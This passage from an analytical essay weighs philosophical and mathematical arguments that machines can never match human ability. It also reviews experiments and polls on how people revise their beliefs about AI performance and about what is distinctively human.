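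Unlike the regress, this objection applies to programs that learn. If it is right, programs without bodies should generalise in strange ways, and some do. Since 2013 researchers have known that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer. But language models understand a good deal about kites and presents without having held either. People with bodies wrote the text these models were trained on, and it seems to contain more of what those people know than Dreyfus expected. If some skills do need a body, engineers can try to provide one. Dreyfus accepted that people might be able to build an artificial agent with a body from the right components, so even if he was right about computers, he wasn't defending the "never" position.

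### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain is too complex a system for any computer to model, and they argue that machine learning does not get around this problem. They contrast complex systems with simple ones such as the planets, where the same few forces always act on the same bodies and one set of equations keeps working. In a complex system, the parts and their interactions keep changing and small differences grow into large ones, so the past is a poor sample of the future. A program that learns from data summarizes past cases, and it works only if new cases resemble them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human conversation keeps producing cases that don't.

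The doubtful step is from "nobody can model the brain" to "nobody can build something that does what the brain does". Weather is also a complex system, and although no forecaster can say where a thunderstorm will be in six weeks, a simulated atmosphere still produces the right kind of thunderstorms in the right season. Similarly, to be as good at philosophy as Barry Smith, a machine would only have to say things as good as what he says, without being able to predict what he will say.

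Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this underestimates the problem, because in human affairs the *kinds* of events change as well. But people also learn from a limited past, and they still cope with conversations unlike any they have had. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a brain can do this and no computer can. The difficulty of writing equations for the brain doesn't explain it, since the brain doesn't use those equations either.

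Landgrebe and Smith once made a prediction that evidence could contradict. *There Is No General AI* (2019) argued that no computer could pass Turing's test, because it is mathematically impossible to program one to handle the variety of human dialogue. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, reported a test in which interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5. When the researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that they meant dialogue in its full generality, not five-minute chats. But they would then have to say how long a conversation would be enough, or their claim will rule out less each time a machine does better.

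### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the Dutch cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, makes a more precise argument. Unlike Penrose, they grant that human thought is a form of computation, which implies that a program that behaves like a person exists, at least mathematically. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program in practice by learning from data.

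They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many perfect records as she likes of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n binary digits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 in a given situation, a program that chose at random would look human 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat chance by the margin ε(n), which may be tiny but can't shrink too fast as situations get more complicated. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

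The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara, a theoretical computer scientist, proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable even though the two cases are so far apart. The time needed to solve it grows so fast with n that it can't be solved in practice when n is large.

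Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the program it produced on new strings. The solver would repeat this a number of times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if not, there is almost certainly none. A fast way to learn human behaviour would therefore quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

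They call this the Ingenia Theorem and conclude that any AI people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human but makes errors in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. Learning the parts separately would not help, because if engineers could learn and join the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

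Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The data in the story about Dr Ingenia are records of human behaviour, but the proof allows any data that a computer could generate efficiently. The solver gives Dr Ingenia's method strings and labels that need not resemble anything people do, and a method could be useless on those but excellent at learning human behaviour. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn *everything*, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

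Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the same proof would show that programs cannot learn to classify these photographs well, which they did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. Those tasks are learnable because they have structure, and so does human behaviour. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

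Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones whose results cannot be learned, such as encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories, so they would do this on paper, and learning might be much easier if the data included their notes. Without the notes the task is impossible, but this is uninteresting because neither a program nor another person can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

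Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as written, leaving a conjecture. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown whether human behaviour has enough structure for a machine to learn it. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, published his criticism in 2026. The same year, van Rooij and Guest published a further warning to psychologists about AI, and Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* quotes van Rooij as saying that they can't rely on it "as if it's a cheat code". That advice is about how to do science and doesn't fill the gap in the proof.

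Finding an error like this can matter more than anything a machine does. The reader described earlier was 95 per cent sure of an argument for "never", and five independent milestones would lower her confidence in "never" from 97.5 per cent to 55. If a critic persuades her that the argument has only a 10 per cent chance of being sound, her confidence should fall just as far without any milestones.

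Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that rigorous tests will quickly show any learned system to be qualitatively different from people. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If that is taken literally, no result could count against the prediction, because a pass would only show that the test was too easy. The prediction would be more useful if they named a test in advance.

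Even a sound version of the theorem would leave several ways to reach human-level ability. It concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so it does not give a size at which a machine must fail. Dr Ingenia may use any method, but in the formal problem she learns only from samples of human behaviour. Real programs can also learn by trial and error, and engineers might copy the structure of a brain. The theorem is also about behaving *like* people, but a program can outperform people at a task without doing so. For example, a chess program that beats everyone plays moves that no person would.

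Researchers can test specific claims about learning. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as languages that are possible. Julie Kallini and colleagues checked this in 2024 by scrambling English according to unnatural rules and training small models on the results. The models had more trouble with the scrambled versions than with ordinary English. The experiment was modest, but it tested a sceptical claim directly, which most of these arguments do not allow.

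### Arguments that leave performance alone

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese Room argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers he passes back are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

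Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The room's ability is the same whoever is right, since Searle assumes from the start that its answers are perfect. Even if a machine matched people at everything, he would still say it didn't understand what it was doing.

The Catholic Church makes its case in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. Its premises are that a human being is a unity of body and soul, and that intelligence belongs to the whole person, including their relationships and their openness to truth, goodness and God, whereas AI researchers define intelligence by what a system can do. From its premises, the note concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability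 to think".

The note acknowledges that AI often rivals or surpasses human speed and skill, and that it can produce text and images that nobody can tell from human work. It says that AI cannot *currently* replicate some things, such as moral discernment and authentic relationships. Pope Leo XIV took the same position in a June 2025 message to a conference on AI in Rome, writing that access to data "must not be confused with intelligence".

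The argument depends mostly on the definition. Someone who accepts it can consistently expect machines to do every job that people do, so no benchmark could make her give it up. *Antiqua et nova* doesn't commit Catholics to the riskier view that the soul makes a visible difference to what people can do, which a machine could refute by doing the same things.

### The case that machines will get there

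Arguments for convergence should be examined in the same way. The best known is Brooks's, that people are themselves machines. The brain is about 1.4 kilograms of tissue that runs on roughly 20 watts, and it has every human ability, so matter arranged in the right way can have those abilities. This is good evidence that machines matching people is physically possible, provided that nothing non-physical contributes to human abilities. The effects of injuries, drugs and anaesthetics on what people can do support that premise but don't prove it.

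But the brain shows only that one arrangement works, and people didn't design it. Parents produce new human brains without knowing how, so their doing so doesn't show that people can engineer one. To extend the argument from brains to computers, a defender of convergence must also claim that a computer can reproduce whatever physical process gives people their abilities.

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed that a computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. People sometimes mistake this proposal, known as the Church–Turing thesis, for a proof that a computer can simulate every physical process, which is still an open question. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a state a computer could calculate and reaches one that it couldn't, but as far as anyone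 knows, their starting state is too artificial to occur in nature. Brains are also warm and noisy, so it would be surprising if thought depended on details too fine for a computer to approximate. These points make Penrose's view look unlikely but don't refute it.

Convergence doesn't strictly depend on this claim. If the brain uses some process that computers can't simulate, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. A discovery in Penrose's favour would therefore be strong evidence against human-level computers, but much weaker evidence against human-level machines in general.

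A harder problem is that people may never build a machine that is possible in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a search method that is sure to find it in a realistic time. An ordinary forecast does not need that guarantee, since people often have good reason to expect an invention before anyone can prove that it will work. But the objection to the word "inevitable" is fair, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved inevitability.

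Evolution may be evidence against the claim that matching human ability is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy points out that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures who talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the Earth was exponentially lucky or computer scientists are wrong about P ≠ NP, the unproven but widely held assumption that some problems have no fast solution even though their answers are quick to check. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption than believe in that much luck, but it is easier to doubt that the task is intractable.

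Evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck, and this is hard to rule out. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are, so their existence reveals little about how hard it is to produce intelligence. Evolution also had several billion years and an enormous number of organisms. Engineers have goals and can study working brains, but nobody knows how far these advantages make up for the difference in time and numbers.

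Belief in convergence rests on several steps, and doubt about any of them should weaken it. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that a machine with human abilities is physically possible, 80 per cent sure that people could find a workable design if so, and 90 per cent sure that they would then build it, rather than ban the work, lose interest or die out first. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 71 per cent, which is how confident she should be in convergence. The existence of brains supports only the first step, that such a machine is physically possible. The other two probabilities are forecasts, and evidence about progress, cost and politics should change them.

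### What each argument rules out

| Argument | What it rules out | Whether evidence can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not computers | A computer with the whole open-ended mathematical ability of a person | Not through any finite set of results; logicians can attack the premise that people know they are consistent |
| The brain uses physics that no computer can simulate | A computer that fully reproduces human thought | Yes, through physics and neuroscience |
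| Written rules can't capture relevance | Common sense in programs that work from written rules | Yes, but it doesn't apply to programs that learn |
| Human-like learning needs a human-like body | Programs without bodies that generalise as people do | Yes, through tests on unfamiliar cases |
| Brains are too complex to model | A computer that masters human dialogue in full generality | Yes, if its defenders say what would count as mastery |
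| Learning human behaviour is intractable | A learned program that behaves like people in complex situations | Partly; the published proof has a gap, and its defenders can call any test that a machine passes too easy |
| The Chinese Room | Understanding that comes from running a program alone | No; it assumes perfect performance |
| *Antiqua et nova* | Thought in the sense that involves the whole person | No; it allows machines to match human performance |
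| The brain is a physical existence proof | A law of nature that reserves human abilities for something non-physical | Weakly, through discoveries about the brain |
| People will build such a machine | Nothing by any particular date | Only when someone attaches a date or a probability |

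## Experiments on how people react to machine performance

People rarely write down what they expect of a machine before it does something new. In an experiment, a researcher can ask people what they expect before showing them what the machine does.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people update their beliefs about how often an AI assistant gives the right answer. They recruited 240 American adults online to do three tasks with what seemed to be one assistant: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering general-knowledge questions about pictures. No AI was running. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks.

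Each task had ten rounds. In each round, a participant chose whether to answer herself or let the assistant answer, and then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one. She then rated how likely the assistant was to be right next time, from 0 to 100. The researchers had preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose them to suit the results.

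### Half the step that Bayes' rule requires

How much a participant should change her belief about an assistant after one answer depends on how firmly she held that belief. Someone who has used similar assistants for years has reason to change her belief less than someone who is guessing. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked each participant before a task what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong.

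Suppose she starts at 50 per cent and says that she would go to 60 after a right answer and 40 after a wrong one. She is then treating her starting belief as if it rested on four earlier answers, two of them right. If b⁺ and b⁻ are her two replies, written as fractions, the number of imaginary earlier answers is

n = 1 / (b⁺ − b⁻) − 1

and if she started at b₀ and the assistant has since been right c times in t rounds, her belief should be

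(n × b₀ + c) / (n + t)

If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, a participant who follows Bayes' rule perfectly should end with an estimate of 11/14, or 79 per cent. If it is right three times out of ten, she should end at 36 per cent. After ten rounds, both estimates are still some way from the true figures of 90 and 30 per cent, so being slow to reach those figures is not in itself a mistake.

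The participants changed their reports in the right direction, but by only 0.52 of a point for every point the rule required. The woman in the example should go from 50 to 60 after the first right answer, and a typical participant in her position would have gone to about 55. Some people gave replies that made no sense, such as saying they would trust the assistant more after a mistake. Depending on how the researchers dealt with these people, the figure fell as low as 0.47. The pattern was similar in all three tasks.

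This test is fairer than comparing people's beliefs with the truth, because it takes as given each person's starting belief and how firmly they hold it. But it relies on people knowing how firm their beliefs are. If a participant says that one right answer would move her belief to 60 and it then moves it to 55, the experiment can't show whether she reacted too weakly or overestimated beforehand how easily it would sway her.

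Participants' ratings were reflected in their behavior, as those who rated the assistant higher handed more decisions over to it. Before participants had seen the assistant do anything, their ratings were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

### Reports that stay the same

People can average half a step by taking half a step every time, or by taking a full step half the time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, went back to the same data, 7,200 rounds from the same 240 people, to see which had happened. In 67.3 per cent of the rounds, the participant gave exactly the same number after seeing the result as before. The researchers then recalculated the size of the average step while leaving out more and more of these flat reports:

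| Reports included | Points moved for each point Bayes' rule required |
|---|---|
| All that the researchers could classify | 0.49 |
| Without the tasks in which a participant's belief was best described as never changing | 0.68 |
| Only tasks in which a participant changed her number at least twice | 0.72 |
| Only the reports that changed | 0.95 |

The last row includes only the reports that changed. Leaving out the others removes the weakest reactions, which raises the figure however participants responded to the evidence. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the 0.95, which is close to a perfect reaction, as a description of the data and not as a measure of how well people learn. The under-reaction in the first row remains, but the new analysis shows that it comes mostly from evidence that produced no change in people's reports.

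An unchanged report may hide a small change of mind. Someone who thinks in multiples of ten might go from 50 to 54 without moving the slider. If rounding were the only cause, she would jump to 60 after another right answer or two, and over a long series her average step would be about right. Ten rounds may be too few for everyone's reports to catch up, so rounding could explain part of the shortfall, along with boredom and the effort of moving a slider thirty times.

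Some participants never changed their estimate of the assistant's performance during any task, through all thirty rounds. Their first estimates were about as wrong as everyone else's, and the assistant's results differed just as much from what they expected. By the end of a task, the other participants had cut their average error from about 31 points to 21, while these participants were still wrong by about 30. Their starting beliefs seem to have been somewhat firmer, but even a firm belief should move a little. Knowledge of AI, trust in automation and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict who would keep the same estimate throughout a task.

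The further a result was from what a participant had expected, the more likely she was to change her number. She was also slightly more likely to change it after a mistake than after an equally surprising success. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a stronger version of this effect "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make errors avoid it even when it outperforms a human forecaster. Among these participants, the difference between successes and mistakes was small, and people learned too little from both.

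Professionals can also under-react. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who estimated that radiologists gave an AI's reading of an X-ray too little weight compared with their own first impression.

### Beliefs near certainty

Kovach and colleagues tested how people use a machine's advice, rather than what they think of the machine. They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each photograph was over 21. An AI assistant then gave one of two answers, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their own. About half the participants knew how accurate the assistant was.

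When the assistant's advice contradicted them, participants with extreme beliefs changed their minds the most, and those near the middle changed less. Bayes' rule implies the opposite: someone at 99 per cent should move far less than someone at 50. Even participants at exactly 0 or 100 per cent moved, though under Bayes' rule they should not have moved at all. The pattern was the same whether or not participants had information about the assistant's accuracy.

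People who tell a researcher they are certain may not mean it in the mathematical sense, in which no evidence could change their minds. Many of these participants probably meant that the face looked old. If people who say that machines will "never" match us are using the word as loosely, they may be more open to evidence than strict certainty would allow. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because a guess about a stranger's age is easier to give up than a view one has defended for years.

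### From one answer to general ability

A single result matters more if people apply it to other tasks. Biswas and colleagues could measure how much beliefs carried over because their participants used the same assistant on successive tasks. Participants whose belief in the assistant's ability was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 by a simpler calculation. The assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted people's starting beliefs on the next, but only through its effect on what they believed after the earlier task.

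The researchers count any such carry-over as an error because they regard the tasks as unrelated and think a rational person would judge each one afresh. That seems too strict. The participants had reason to believe that one system was doing all three tasks, and systems that are good at one thing are often good at others. Someone who learns that a new colleague can't spell will reasonably wonder a little about his arithmetic. The inference misled people in this experiment because the researchers had made the assistant bad at grammar and excellent with pictures.

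The mistake is more serious when people assume that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected almost 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 kinds of task. People saw how a person or machine had answered one question and said whether this changed what they expected on a different question. Their guesses were regular enough for a program to predict, but language models did not fit these patterns well. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes elsewhere had made them too confident.

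The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect machines to find the same tasks easy or hard that humans do. If an AI fails at something people find easy, they conclude that it must be bad at everything harder. If it succeeds at something people find hard, they conclude that it must be good at everything easier. Both inferences would be sensible about a person. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost trust after wrong answers that a person would be unlikely to give, even though these were no more informative about the AI's quality than other wrong answers.

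Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a champion chess program would have general intelligence. Chess is hard for people, and the people who excel at it can also hold a conversation, so he projected the same combination of abilities onto machines. A sceptic who concludes that a program can't really reason because it failed a child's puzzle makes the same assumption in the other direction. In each case the result deserves some weight, but how much depends on whether the abilities go together in machines, and people's experience of other people is a poor guide to that.

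People also generalise from one machine to others. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Benjamin Richardson, Panda Kumar Sachin and Aaron Schecter (2024), who found that after one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. One program's failure is weak evidence about machines in general.

### What people think makes them human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin studied a different reaction to machine performance, in which people rethink their views of humans. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they began when AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. They noticed that people discussing it often grew defensive and turned to tasks that machines still couldn't do. To Santoro, these people seemed to want reassurance that nothing had changed.

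Five studies published in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all, began with a list of 20 human attributes. Machines already had ten of these in some form, including computation, language, logic, memory and recognising faces. The other ten seemed to belong only to people, such as having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, a personality, morals, love and relationships. To check this division, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the attributes that machines shared and large for the others.

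In the main experiment, about 800 people read one of two articles. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

The article on trees controlled for the effect of reading about something impressive that isn't human. A further study tested whether the effect came from the habit of describing a non-human thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the effect appeared again.

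Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, but an older, different idea already has that name, so "Santoro and Monin's effect" is clearer. They had expected people to downgrade the attributes that machines shared, as Hofstadter downgraded chess. Instead, participants who had just read about AI thought logic, language and memory as essential to human nature as other people did, and placed more value on the attributes that machines lacked.

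The result is therefore weaker evidence of moving goalposts than it first seems. Changing a test after a machine passes it protects a claim about machines, whereas saying that love is essential to being human makes no claim about what machines can do, now or later. A person could say it while expecting machines to outperform her at every job. People also naturally focus on differences when they compare humans with something new. Someone who had just read about dolphins, for example, might emphasize writing and cooking because dolphins do neither.

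The design also compares group averages. It shows that the article made a difference, but not which readers it affected, how firmly they held their views, or whether the difference lasted until the next day.

Santoro and Monin gathered their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened by them. They also note that machines are taking on more of the attributes considered distinctively human. In 2022, a sense of humour and a personality still seemed out of machines' reach, but many people would now dispute that. If people kept responding by calling some further attribute essential, that would look much more like moving the goalposts than anything in the original studies.

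Using a machine may have a different effect from reading about one. A newsletter post by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, summarises an experiment in which people saw what ChatGPT could write. Afterwards, they were less sure that the ability to do things, or even to feel, was unique to the human mind. Their doubts about doing things are easy to justify, since they had just seen a program do something. Their doubts about feeling go beyond the evidence, because a program trained on human writing would be expected to produce fluent text whether or not it felt anything.

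### The same picture with a different label

In 2023, Kobe Millet and colleagues published *Defending humankind*, which reports four experiments with 1,708 participants. They showed people the same artworks and varied only the label. When the label named an AI as the artist, people liked a work less, found it less creative, and felt less awe. The effect was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

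Earlier and later studies differ on what the AI label damages. In a 2022 experiment, *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, about 250 people judged art they believed was by a man, a woman or an AI. The supposed artist's gender made no difference. People who thought the artist was an AI reported less emotion, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). They also attributed less sensitivity to the artist, and this gap was twice as large. The label therefore changed people's opinion of the artist more than their own response to the work.

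PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork* (2023) reports on a study that used 30 paintings, all made by AI. The researchers told participants that people had made some of them. Participants gave nearly equal ratings for liking and beauty under either label, but they rated the paintings labelled as AI-made lower for depth because they did not believe an AI could communicate emotion, a story or anything profound. One of the researchers said that people who dislike AI could find this a relief.

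Valuing the same picture less after learning who made it isn't obviously a mistake. If a painting is partly a message from someone, then a picture with nobody behind it lacks something, however good it looks, and most people would feel the same about a love letter. Lower ratings for meaning and sensitivity may therefore reflect a reasonable view of what art is for. Lower ratings for creativity are harder to defend this way, at least if a creative picture is one that is new and good, because the label changes neither its novelty nor its quality.

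Someone who believes that only people are creative may admire a picture and then learn that a program made it. She can give up some of her belief, or she can decide that the picture is not so creative after all. The second response keeps the belief but requires her to revise her first judgement of the picture, which should be harder the more she admired it at first. Millet and colleagues' results fit this account, since the people who believed most strongly that only humans are creative marked the pictures down most. But the researchers used this belief to explain the ratings, and did not test whether seeing good art by a machine weakened the belief.

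People can also keep believing that machines can't be creative by concluding that a person made the picture. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found, according to its subtitle, that people who love AI-generated art think a human made it. When this happens, the pictures that should be the strongest evidence against the belief don't weaken it, because their admirers credit a human artist and attribute only the pictures they find ugly or lifeless to machines. Someone could look at thousands of pictures this way and honestly report that she had never seen a good one by AI.

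The label matters less outside art than these studies suggest. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice written by a person or an AI, under a label that was sometimes false. Under either label, they preferred the AI's advice on overall quality, understanding of the other person's situation and how strongly it conveyed a wish to help. The researchers had predicted that people would rate advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but participants did not.

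This result is striking because people in Santoro and Monin's studies considered empathy among the most distinctively human traits. One possible reason for the difference is that people value advice for its usefulness but value art partly for who made it. Another is that attitudes changed between 2022 and 2026, as people got used to asking programs for help. The experiments differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations, but together they show that people don't always discount good work once they know a machine did it.

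### Machines that make people seem less human

Santoro and Monin found that news about AI leads people to emphasise what is special about humans. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a machine can also lower people's view of one another. They showed 195 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Half saw it dancing to music, and half saw it running and jumping over obstacles. All then read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue robot.

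People who had seen the robot dance attributed more of a mind to it than those who had seen it jump, with averages of 3.3 and 2.8 on a seven-point scale. The participants then answered questions about employees that seemed unrelated to robots. They said how far they supported replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and fitting them with wristbands to track every movement. Those who had seen the robot dance were more willing to accept such treatment, with an average of 3.0 against 2.6. For the wristbands alone, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

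Kim and McGill explain this by arguing that comparing robots with humans makes people see the two as more alike. When a robot seems to have feelings, people place it in roughly the same category as humans. They still think it has less of a mind than a person, which lowers their view of the whole category, including people. The researchers checked whether participants felt threatened or wanted power over others, and neither explained the result.

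If this account is right, the effect should disappear when a robot is too strange to belong in the same category. In a second experiment with 451 people, some participants also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among participants who were not told this, the dancing robot again led people to see others as less human (3.3 against 3.0 on a dehumanisation scale). The effect reversed among those who were told (2.8 against 3.2). If the effect came from a threat to human superiority, it should have been strongest when the robot was most powerful, so the reversal is good evidence against that explanation.

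In another experiment, Kim and McGill compared machines that had emotional ability with machines that had only intellectual ability. Only the machines with emotional ability lowered people's view of humans. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, calls this effect an unintended consequence of building machines that seem to care.

These findings don't contradict Santoro and Monin's. Their studies asked which attributes are essential to being human, while these asked how much of those attributes other people have. A person might decide that warmth is what makes us human and also see less of it in her colleagues. The machines also differed. Most readers of an article on the AI revolution probably thought of calculation and language, while the dancing robot seemed to be enjoying itself, which only humans were supposed to do.

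Both results concern the gap people see between their own ability and that of machines, which can narrow if they rate machines higher or themselves lower. None of the participants had to say whether machines would ever match people.

### The belief that the experiments leave out

Almost all of these experiments measure what people think of a machine now, or what they think of human beings. In none of them do researchers ask people how likely it is that machines will ever match human ability, show them evidence and then ask again. The participants spend minutes on the task, and few have any reason to care about the answer after they are paid.

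In the multi-task experiment, participants saw the right answer immediately after every round, had money at stake and had no reputation to protect, yet most of the time they didn't change their minds. People who believe machines will never match human ability get no such feedback, and they may have argued for their view in public. One might therefore expect them to be no more responsive to evidence.

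But the cases differ in ways that could weaken this conclusion. A single answer about grammar is trivial evidence, while a machine doing something a person had thought impossible is strong evidence, and surprise was the best predictor of slider movement. An experiment that recorded only final answers also would not distinguish people who never touched the slider from people who had expected the machine to succeed, because their belief rests on an argument of principle.

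Reading a few paragraphs about AI can shift beliefs that matter a great deal to people, at least briefly. The last study in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* was a preregistered experiment in which 1,400 people with a range of religious beliefs read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, matched by subject. Those who read about AI reported less religious conviction. The researchers were looking for a temporary change, and a slightly lower score on a questionnaire is far from a loss of faith. Still, this is a rare experiment on a belief that many people have held since childhood.

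Researchers know even less about what happens over years of use. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* examines how prolonged contact with AI changes what people expect of other humans, and it started from the observation that little is known about this. Someone who works with a capable program every day gets far more evidence than any participant in these studies, but gets it gradually and may adjust to each improvement without asking what it implies.

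An experiment on the belief that machines will never match people could use most of Biswas and colleagues' method. The researchers would ask participants how probable it is that machines will ever match people across the full range of abilities. They would then name something no machine has done and ask how likely it is to happen within two years if machines will eventually match people, and how likely if they never will. These answers give each participant's prior and likelihood ratio, from which Bayes' rule gives the probability they should hold after two years, whether or not the milestone is reached. The researchers would then ask for their actual probability again. They would have to stay in touch with participants for the two years, and some participants would refuse to give different answers to the two questions about the milestone, which would itself be useful to know.

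## What the public says, from poll to poll

Twice a year since January 2021, the polling company YouGov has asked about a thousand American adults which of several statements about robots they most agree with. The choices are that most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to do so in the future, and that they never will. People can also answer "none of these" or "don't know" (Our World in Data, *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future*, 2026).

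YouGov's series *Robot intelligence* comes close to asking about the "never" position directly. Its eleven waves up to the end of 2025 cover nearly two years before ChatGPT and three years after it. Comparable figures over such a long period are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out. A search did not turn up the percentages for each wave, so it is unclear here whether the "never" position has become less common in the United States since 2021. A small change would prove little anyway, because with a thousand people in each wave, a share of about 20 per cent has to move by three or four points between two waves to be distinguishable from chance.

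In an early British poll by YouGov, 21 per cent of people thought robots had already overtaken human intelligence, 38 per cent thought they would, and 20 per cent thought they never would. YouGov now asks about 2,000 adults the same question twice a year in *How intelligent Brits think robots are*. In October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared, 19 per cent said "never", according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023).

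The share who said "will in the future" had meanwhile risen from 38 to 50 per cent, but some of that increase may have come from "already", for which TruePublica gives no separate figure. Excluding "never" and the 18 per cent who didn't know leaves 63 per cent, so between 50 and 63 per cent thought robots had overtaken people or would do so. That total was 59 per cent in the early poll, so there may have been no overall shift towards the convergence view.

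YouGov has also asked Americans how likely it is that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. In March 2025, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 13 per cent said it already was, 47 per cent called it very or somewhat likely, and 24 per cent called it unlikely, including 9 per cent who chose "not likely at all". YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the same question two years earlier, in *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023). If that poll's figures run in the usual order, from "very likely" down, 23 per cent called it unlikely then. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "any technology" rather than AI, and 23 per cent called it unlikely.

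So in both countries the share of doubters seems to have stayed about the same while language models improved a great deal. But according to YouGov, twice as many Americans now say computers are already more intelligent than people as said so in 2022. If the share of doubters did hold steady, that increase probably came mostly from respondents who had expected computers to become more intelligent than people later or had been unsure.

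### Ability by ability

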